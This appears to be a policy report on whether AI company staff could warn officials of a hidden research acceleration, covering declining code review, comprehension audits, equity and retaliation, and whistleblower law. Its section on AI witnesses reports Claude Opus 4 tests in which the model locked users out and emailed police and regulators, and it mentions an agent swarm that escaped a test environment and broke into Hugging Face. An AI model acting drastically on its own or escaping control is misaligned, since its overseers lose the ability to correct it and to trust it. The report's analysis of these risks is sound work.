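A company could keep all its researchers and still have few useful witnesses if the researchers no longer followed what their agents were doing. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed which code.

The study covered more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone else can review before they are added.

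The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code by the end. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. The share was usually about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The share was lowest for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk with automated tools, where it fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by 2026.

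Reviewers also wrote fewer comments for each line of code. The rate fell to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. So the data show that reviewers' attention had not kept up with the volume of code, but not that they had become careless.

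Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to AI companies, whose own review records are private. Staff at the companies describe something more extreme. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, wrote that staff have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny of Anthropic described a stage of AI adoption that the company was moving towards, in which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people step in only when something goes wrong.

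These are individual accounts from people who may write about their work partly for effect. But they agree with one another and with randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited in the same paper. In those experiments, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well than those who did not, and were not significantly faster on average.

An employee can notice that work has sped up without reading any code, so staff who no longer understand the details of the research could still warn of an acceleration. They would find it harder to explain what caused it or whether the AI agents had done anything dangerous, and officials who received the warning would want to know both.

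#### Oral examinations for researchers

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether anyone still understands the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, study it in advance, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would have to explain what they had built, why they had built it that way and how it could fail. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

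At least one person would have to understand each important part. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. If a team didn't meet this requirement, the company would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until the team showed it had caught up.

The number of audits needed follows from the same arithmetic as the disclosure model. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5% would fail. As of October 2026, nobody had tried the method at a leading AI company. The proposed trial of 22 audits would last about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time.

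The audits are meant to keep research under human control, but they would also help with early warning. In each one, outsiders would meet the people who knew most about a piece of work. If a company repeatedly failed its audits, a regulator would know that its staff could no longer serve as informed witnesses.

### Logs in place of people

Automation may also make research easier to inspect. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, including written reasoning and other intermediate results, so an auditor can examine their work more closely than a person's. These logs would normally record important decisions that a human team might make over lunch and never write down. A company can also monitor its agents continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves.

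If AI does the research, each remaining insider could be a more valuable witness. A Manhattan Project worker who wanted to know what was happening in the next building had to ask someone. An employee with access to AI agents' logs could find out what thousands of agents had done that week, perhaps by using an AI system to search and summarise the logs. A few such employees might know more than hundreds of researchers used to.

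But the company owns the logs. It can restrict access, delete records or keep them for only a short time, and it can see who has searched for what. Logs also can't replace an employee who decides to contact a regulator. They would help an inspector who already had a right to see them much more than they would help the public find out that an inspection was needed.

### Could AI systems be witnesses?

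An AI agent that does the research also reads the evidence, and it may try to report what it finds. Anthropic saw this behavior in tests of Claude Opus 4, which it described in the system card, a safety report published with the model in May 2025. Testers gave the model access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by the people it was working for, and instructions to act boldly or take initiative. In these tests it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test it found signs that a fictional drug company had falsified clinical trial data, and it wrote to American regulators.

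The testers had set up situations that invited models to report flagrant wrongdoing. A model that reports faked drug trials might not treat fast AI research as wrongdoing, and many employees might not either.

Developers have since told their models not to blow the whistle on their own. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle. But it tells Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document, listed whistleblowing among the goals that a model should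 not pursue on its own.

The worry about mistakes is reasonable. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform had a one in 10,000 chance of sending regulators a false accusation on a given day, regulators would receive about three a day from that platform alone.

Copies of a model also violate the assumption of independence much more than human colleagues do, because they all have the same training, while thirty thousand employees would differ in their consciences and debts. If that training leaves even a small tendency to report, at least one of thirty thousand copies will probably do so, but if the company trains the tendency away, it silences all of them.

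An inspector could get around the ban on unauthorised reports by questioning the model with the company's agreement, much as METR interviewed Anthropic's staff. The model might have no memory of earlier work, so the inspector would have to give it the logs and ask what they showed. The inspector would also need some assurance that the company had not trained the model to give reassuring answers.

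## Whether staff who know would speak: equity, loyalty and retaliation

The chance that a secret gets out depends heavily on *p*, the probability that any one person who knows it will speak in a given month. At a leading AI company, that person probably has a lot of money in company shares, likes their colleagues and believes in the work. Each of these can keep someone quiet, although money and belief in the work sometimes make it easier to speak.

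### How shares can keep someone quiet

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar rights. They promise new employees shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, in instalments, typically over several years and often only after a minimum stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that staff there must stay six months before any shares vest, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*.

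Staff at a private company can't sell their vested shares on a public market, so they usually wait for a *tender offer*, a sale that the company organises. The company decides when the sale happens, who may sell and how much. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. Someone excluded from these sales may hold shares worth millions but be unable to turn them into cash.

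A stock market listing removes most of this control. Staff may first have to wait out a *lock-up*, a period after the listing when existing shareholders cannot sell. After that, they can sell vested shares without the company's approval, subject to insider trading rules, so the company can threaten only their unvested equity.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. While preparing to list, it worked on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering and considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. OpenAI was still private, with a listing expected in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

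Owning shares can also discourage an employee who is sure of staying anonymous. If a warning leads to strict regulation and the share price falls by 10%, an employee with $16 million in shares loses $1.6 million whether or not anyone finds out who spoke. But revealing a hidden acceleration could instead raise the share price. Unlike news of a fraud, which destroys a company's value, news that a company is far ahead of its rivals might please investors, at least until governments responded.

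### OpenAI's exit agreements

Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits, than in salary. They could sell these units only in tender offers run by the company. The paperwork they signed on joining used to require them to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against OpenAI, within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, the company could cancel their units, even vested ones. Few people seem to have noticed this term when they joined.

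The release for staff leaving OpenAI came with a permanent non-disparagement agreement that they were not allowed to mention. They had about two months to choose between most of their savings and the right to criticise the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He had about $2 million in vested equity at stake, 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He described his decision on the forum LessWrong, and in May the news site Vox reported on the agreements.

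OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and Altman's signature. It also published a letter warning a departing employee that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual.

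The case supports both sides of the argument about insiders. The agreements worked for years, and most people who left apparently signed. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the others may have had nothing critical to say. But a single refusal exposed the arrangement, and OpenAI stopped defending it within a week of the public learning about it.

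The threat Kokotajlo exposed was also unusually easy to judge. Anyone can understand a threat to take away a person's savings, and documents proved that it had been made. An employee who reported that research had sped up fourfold would find that claim harder to explain and to prove.

### Weighing the loss against a reward

The sums are now much larger. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity after the listing, an average of nearly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). At least 400 early hires were set to be worth $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). Recent hires have much less. Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares after four months.

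A rough calculation shows how the different parts of this wealth affect the choice. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested ones, and would earn $4 million less over the rest of their career if the industry stopped hiring them. Suppose also that the company always fires people it identifies. The expected loss from speaking is then

chance of being identified × (equity lost + career earnings lost)

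A reward would have to offset that loss, and a whistleblower can't count on receiving one. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one tip in five leads to a payment.

| Situation | Wealth at risk | Chance of being identified | Expected loss | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company that can cancel vested shares or block their sale | $20 million | 40% | $8 million | $40 million |
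| Listed company, lock-up over | $10 million | 40% | $4 million | $20 million |
| Listed company, with a safe way to report | $10 million | 5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

If a regulator paid whistleblowers 20% of the penalty, the engineer in the second row would break even only if the company's penalty reached $100 million. In the third row, $12.5 million would be enough. On these numbers, protecting the engineer's identity reduces the engineer's loss more than the listing does, and it costs a government far less than large rewards.

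Existing schemes would usually pay nothing for reporting a hidden acceleration, so the engineer would stay silent in all three situations if money were the only consideration.

The same loss also matters less to a richer person. Kokotajlo risked 85% of his family's wealth. Someone with $60 million in the bank and $10 million in unvested equity would risk five times as much money but would still be very rich after losing it.

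### Stock options at companies that misreport

Research on accounting fraud suggests that equity discourages some employees from speaking up. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied stock options given to ordinary employees rather than top executives. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it is worthless if the share price stays below that level. An employee with many options therefore has a strong interest in bad news staying hidden.

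One study compared companies accused of misreporting their finances with similar companies, and with the same companies in other years. Companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations.

One would expect this pattern if managers used options to discourage staff from talking, but it doesn't prove that they did. Misreporting can push up a company's share price, and options look more attractive to employees when the price is rising. Staff who are optimistic about their company may also accept more of their pay in options and be slower to suspect fraud.

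The result is a reason to expect equity to lower *p* at AI companies, whether or not their managers intend it. These companies have to offer large equity grants to compete for researchers, so a large grant is not evidence that a company has something to hide. The effect may be weaker for a hidden acceleration than for fraud, because exposing an acceleration would not necessarily hurt the share price.

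### What moved 30 whistleblowers

Hardly anyone would blow the whistle if money were the only consideration. Beri and Baker (2026) examined why some people do in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about it.

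Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, but this understates what rewards could do, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that might have paid them. Money might have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

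Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether unclear cases count as retaliation. Employers unjustly fired 20% to 30% of them, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and improved those of 17% to 30%. These results are somewhat less grim than those from the shareholder lawsuits, where 82% of the named employees were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

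Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases. Two other deterrents, social pressure (at least 47%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40%), were about as common. An AI company can't easily be blamed for that doubt. Governments could reduce it by showing that they read reports and follow them up.

The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Its cases are famous ones, in which the whistleblower got the information out. Only 13% of these people sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The sample also has no proper comparison group of people who knew and kept quiet. If most of the silent colleagues had moral worries too, the 87% shows that people who speak nearly always have such worries, but not that the worries usually make people speak.

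Beri and Baker expect AI whistleblowers to lose more than most whistleblowers, because the jobs pay well and the field is small and close-knit. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of any penalty than the SEC pays, unless the penalties are very large.

### People who can afford to leave

Wealth can also free people to speak. An employee who has sold enough shares to live on for life can resign without worrying about the next job, and Anthropic's listing may put thousands of people in this position. The listing therefore gives the longest-serving staff, who are also likely to know the most, less financial reason to stay. Newer staff still have a strong reason to stay because most of their shares are unvested.

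Coxon's resignation shows that staff sometimes leave even when it means giving up equity. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. His resignation post said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and it had more than 115 million views when Mills interviewed him. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could probably afford to give up the Anthropic shares more easily than most people four months into a job.

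In that interview, Coxon described his fears rather than any particular wrongdoing, although the headline calls him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would later. Someone can give this kind of warning under their own name without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Publishing the figures that show how fast a company's research is moving would be much riskier.

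Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Staff at a company where a senior employee can say this may feel fairly safe criticising the general direction of AI, but it is less clear that they would feel safe revealing something the company wanted to keep secret.

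### When loyalty and conscience favour silence

Many people joined these companies because they worried about dangerous AI and wanted careful people to build it. They may be quicker than others to see a hidden acceleration as dangerous. But if they think their own company is the most responsible, they may fear that exposing the acceleration would help a less careful rival. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for much the same reason. Coxon told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

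Plans to donate equity can also discourage staff from speaking out. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fore. An employee with similar plans may feel that speaking out would take millions of dollars from the charities they mean to support.

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, about 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The letter showed how strong staff loyalty can be, but employees also had money at stake because the crisis put a planned share sale in doubt. It also showed that AI staff can act together within days. In a hidden acceleration, however, the same loyalty and financial interests that led staff to support Altman might give them reason to keep the secret.

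Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following spring, was one of the few employees who did not sign. According to his account, as summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about what he considered OpenAI's terrible security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The company reprimanded him for sharing it and later fired him for leaking information that he says was not confidential. He says he was told he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

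Companies can also sideline such people without firing them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies. Executives first favour a team that works on risks, then gradually cut its funding as commercial pressure grows. Some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. The public may get a warning, but the company loses the people most likely to give another.

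### From 13 signatures to 1,100

AI staff have raised concerns publicly much more since 2024. In June of that year, two weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

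The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a company whose practices the letter concerned. The other six had left.

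In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The number of signatories had grown about 85-fold, but signing the second letter took less courage. It made a request to the government and revealed no secrets. Its aim was also fairly close to the views of some employers, since Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown himself two months later. And a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once, whereas the 2024 letter had very few signatories.

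The 2026 letter shows that 1,100 staff were worried enough about automated AI development to say so in public, which eases the earlier doubt that staff might see faster research only as a success. It doesn't show that they would disclose a hidden acceleration. If one in a hundred of them would tell an official what they knew, that would be 11 potential whistleblowers, but only if the company had told them about the acceleration.

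### Anonymous sources and how companies trace them

Most people who reveal something about an AI company now do so anonymously. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. In six, the insider is publicly known, and these cases developed over years. In the other 16, all between March 2025 and February 2026, insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. Of these 16, six concerned OpenAI and five Elon Musk's xAI.

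In April 2025, OpenAI insiders revealed that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. This disclosure was fairly close to what a warning of an acceleration might look like. So staff sometimes tell reporters about the pace of work, at least when they think it has made the work less safe.

People who did give their names have had mixed fortunes. Three of the six founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

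Anonymity lowers the loss that employees can expect from speaking only if the company can't identify them, and AI makes it easier for a company to search for a source. By February 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and find out which employees had seen the information.

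This kind of search works best in a small group. Suppose a news story contains three secret details, and half of the people on the project knew each one, independently of the others. About one person in eight knew all three, which leaves about 125 suspects in a project of 1,000 people but only about four in a project of 30. A company that limits a secret to a few people therefore has fewer potential sources and can catch each of them more easily, so in the model a smaller *n* tends to bring a smaller *p*.

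### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

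The three replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied mishandling sensitive information or leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that the company's latest model might be harder to monitor. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and might give OpenAI an excuse to limit outside auditors.

Each also gave a separate account, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and other reporters collected:

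- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), she said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.
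- **Balesni**, who worked on keeping AI models monitorable, wrote that the three had been fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI gave a very different account, saying that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator and clearly broke its rules on research information. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company said it agreed with their recommendations on outside auditors and monitoring. Its public statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

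OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have good security reasons to protect such details. Nolan also quotes a lawyer who thinks no law protects disclosures to private safety groups. According to Bot Mutiny, no outside review had tested either side's account by 11 October.

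All three had posted on X in September, calling on AI companies to slow down or raising safety concerns. The timing may look suspicious, though many AI employees made similar statements that summer and kept their jobs. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished critics or enforced an ordinary rule.

Their former colleagues may not know which conduct crossed the line either, and they have to decide what is safe to say. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, they may avoid anything that might resemble that conduct. This would quickly affect outside evaluators such as METR, whose work depends on staff answering its questions freely. A cautious employee can give answers that are true and approved but of little use.

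## What the law protects

An employee who wants to say more than that should first ask a lawyer. The answer depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she wants to tell.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps run the computing cluster of a publicly traded AI company. She learns that AI agents have made the company's research four times as fast since the spring, and that its best internal model is far ahead of anything on the market. Nobody outside the company knows. She has seen no forged figures or rigged safety tests, and as far as she can tell, the company has broken no law.

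An employee who reports a hidden AI acceleration is hard to protect, mostly because the acceleration itself violates no law. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so she needs a specific statute to protect her. Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations, and neither California nor the federal government requires a company to report how fast its research is moving.

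### Federal law on fraud and government contracts

The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Congress has usually protected employees of private companies one industry at a time, and it has not yet done so for AI. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978 and, later, the airlines among the industries covered.

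Because the engineer's company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects her if she reports fraud against shareholders or a breach of the SEC's rules. Fast research is neither of these, and not disclosing it usually isn't either. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the anti-fraud rule investors most often sue under, although a half-truth can.

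She should therefore read what the company has told investors. If its annual report describes AI's effect on research as modest, she may have a misleading statement to report. She might also earn a reward, which the SEC can pay when penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. But the SEC awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and by March 2026 its current leadership had charged only one AI-related fraud.

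Sarbanes-Oxley would usually not protect an employee of a private company such as OpenAI. She could still report securities fraud to the SEC, which also has authority over what private companies tell their investors.

Another federal law may help if her company sells AI to the government, as several leading developers do. It protects employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The wording does not require anyone to have broken a law. It also does not require the danger to come from the government contract, though her employer would probably argue that it must. This may be the best existing federal protection for someone in her position, but she would have to show a danger, not just that AI development had sped up.

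### California and SB 53

California's general whistleblower law covers almost every employee in the state, including the engineer. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, it protects employees who have reason to believe that their employer is violating a statute, rule or regulation. Employers also may not adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting such violations (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*), but these protections don't help her if the company has broken no rule.

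SB 53 added protections specifically for AI staff. They apply to a "covered employee", which the statute (reproduced by FindLaw) defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

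A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour clearly qualifies. An engineer whose job is to keep the cluster running probably doesn't, even though she may notice an acceleration first.

#### The threshold for a danger

Even a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable, and it must involve a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also limits the kinds of incident that count:

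- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, so a model used only inside the company can qualify. But a fourfold speed-up doesn't meet the threshold by itself. A safety researcher would need to connect it to a possible disaster, for example by explaining that the company now replaces its models before anyone can test them properly and that the latest one has tried to escape its restrictions.

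The build-up of power that Stix and colleagues warn about fits the definition poorly, because a company could gain enormous economic and political influence from a hidden acceleration without any single incident of this kind.

#### Reporting a false statement instead

SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a violation of the act. The act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Other staff can report such violations under California's general law, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them, so the engineer has better protection for reporting a false statement about a danger than for reporting the danger.

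To use this protection, an employee would need to know what her company had told the state. According to a summary by the California Legislature, a late amendment removed the requirement to publish risk assessments for models in internal use. Companies instead send the state confidential summaries, so she will probably never find out if her company's is misleading.

The same round of amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a fair description for contractors and for engineers who assume the law covers everyone, but it is too harsh for safety staff, who gained a right to report some dangers without identifying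 a violation.

#### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the employee has accused.

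This could work well for a danger that senior managers don't know about, but not for an acceleration they have chosen to hide. Quarterly reports to the board are also slow, because at four times the earlier pace, a year's worth of progress happens in one quarter.

If the company punishes a covered employee, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. If she does, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence.

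This burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Requiring the company to produce strong evidence gives an employee a better chance in such a dispute without assuming that she is telling the truth.

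### The same engineer in New York, Munich or London

The engineer would have stronger protection if she worked in New York. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects someone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section covers employees, former employees and independent contractors, and it has no threshold of 50 deaths.

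Section 740 of New York's Labor Law normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, such as when she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence or when the danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's, so AI staff there depend on Section 740. But the RAISE Act gives companies new duties, and an employee could report a breach of them under Section 740.

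#### The European Union

A colleague in the company's Munich office could rely on the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states had to write into their own laws. It covers current and former workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of AI Act breaches.

The colleague would still have to identify a breach. The AI Act exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, so a company could argue that an acceleration using unreleased models falls outside the act. But the directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally violating it. A company that kept its best model off the market to avoid the EU's checks might fit that description, but no court has settled the question.

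Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models, launched a secure reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to exchange messages with officials anonymously. The engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but European law would do little to stop a Californian employer from dismissing her, so her main protection would be secrecy. Her Munich colleague could also challenge a dismissal in court, where the employer would have to prove that it had other reasons for it.

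#### Britain

British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken. A worker in London could therefore be protected when reporting a dangerous acceleration to their employer. Protection is harder to get when reporting to an outside regulator, because the regulator has to be on an official list and responsible for the matter, and the list mostly covers older fields such as workplace safety, finance and data protection.

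### Senator Grassley's bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI staff nationwide their own whistleblower law. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety, so the engineer would qualify.

The bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, regards the last protection, which applies even when the company has broken no law, as the bill's most important contribution.

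#### What "substantial and specific" means

Congress took the phrase from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. In one of the main cases, Teresa Chambers, who led the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The government dismissed her the next year. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It ruled in 2010 that some of her statements met the standard. She got her job back in 2011, more than six years after losing it.

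If the engineer reported only that research had become four times as fast, her report would probably fail this test. The possible harm is enormous, but she wouldn't have said what might happen or when. She would have a stronger case if she could report, for example, that 20,000 agents can change the code that monitors them, that staff review only a small fraction of the changes, and that the company plans to give a stronger model the same access next month.

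An employee who reports a hidden acceleration may have a stronger case on national security grounds than on public health grounds, because a large secret lead could affect the balance of power between countries even if it injured nobody. She would still need to describe a specific danger, but the bill has no minimum number of deaths and no list of qualifying disasters.

#### Gaps in the bill

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but propose a long list of changes. They work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which both favour stronger protection.

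Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could point to even a feeble response and say it was appropriate. If the engineer's managers had set up a committee to "monitor acceleration risks", she might spend years arguing about whether that was enough.

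The bill reduces this problem by protecting an employee who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would only have to show that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate. Removing the words would still make the law easier for her to understand before she takes the risk of reporting.

The remedies may also be too small. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, plus damages and legal costs, but the bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on the median pay received half of it in cash and won after two years out of work, double back pay on the cash portion would be about $1.1 million. If she had also lost $6 million in unvested shares, that would be less than a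 fifth of their value. A court might award more, but the case law on unvested equity is unsettled.

Several groups of possible witnesses would have weak protection or none:

- **Outside evaluators** are often neither employees nor contractors of the AI company they assess. An embedded evaluator who discovered an acceleration might fall outside the bill.
- **Staff on work visas** could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs. The bill says nothing about immigration status.
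- **People who report a breach of state law**, such as SB 53, would not get federal protection for that report alone.

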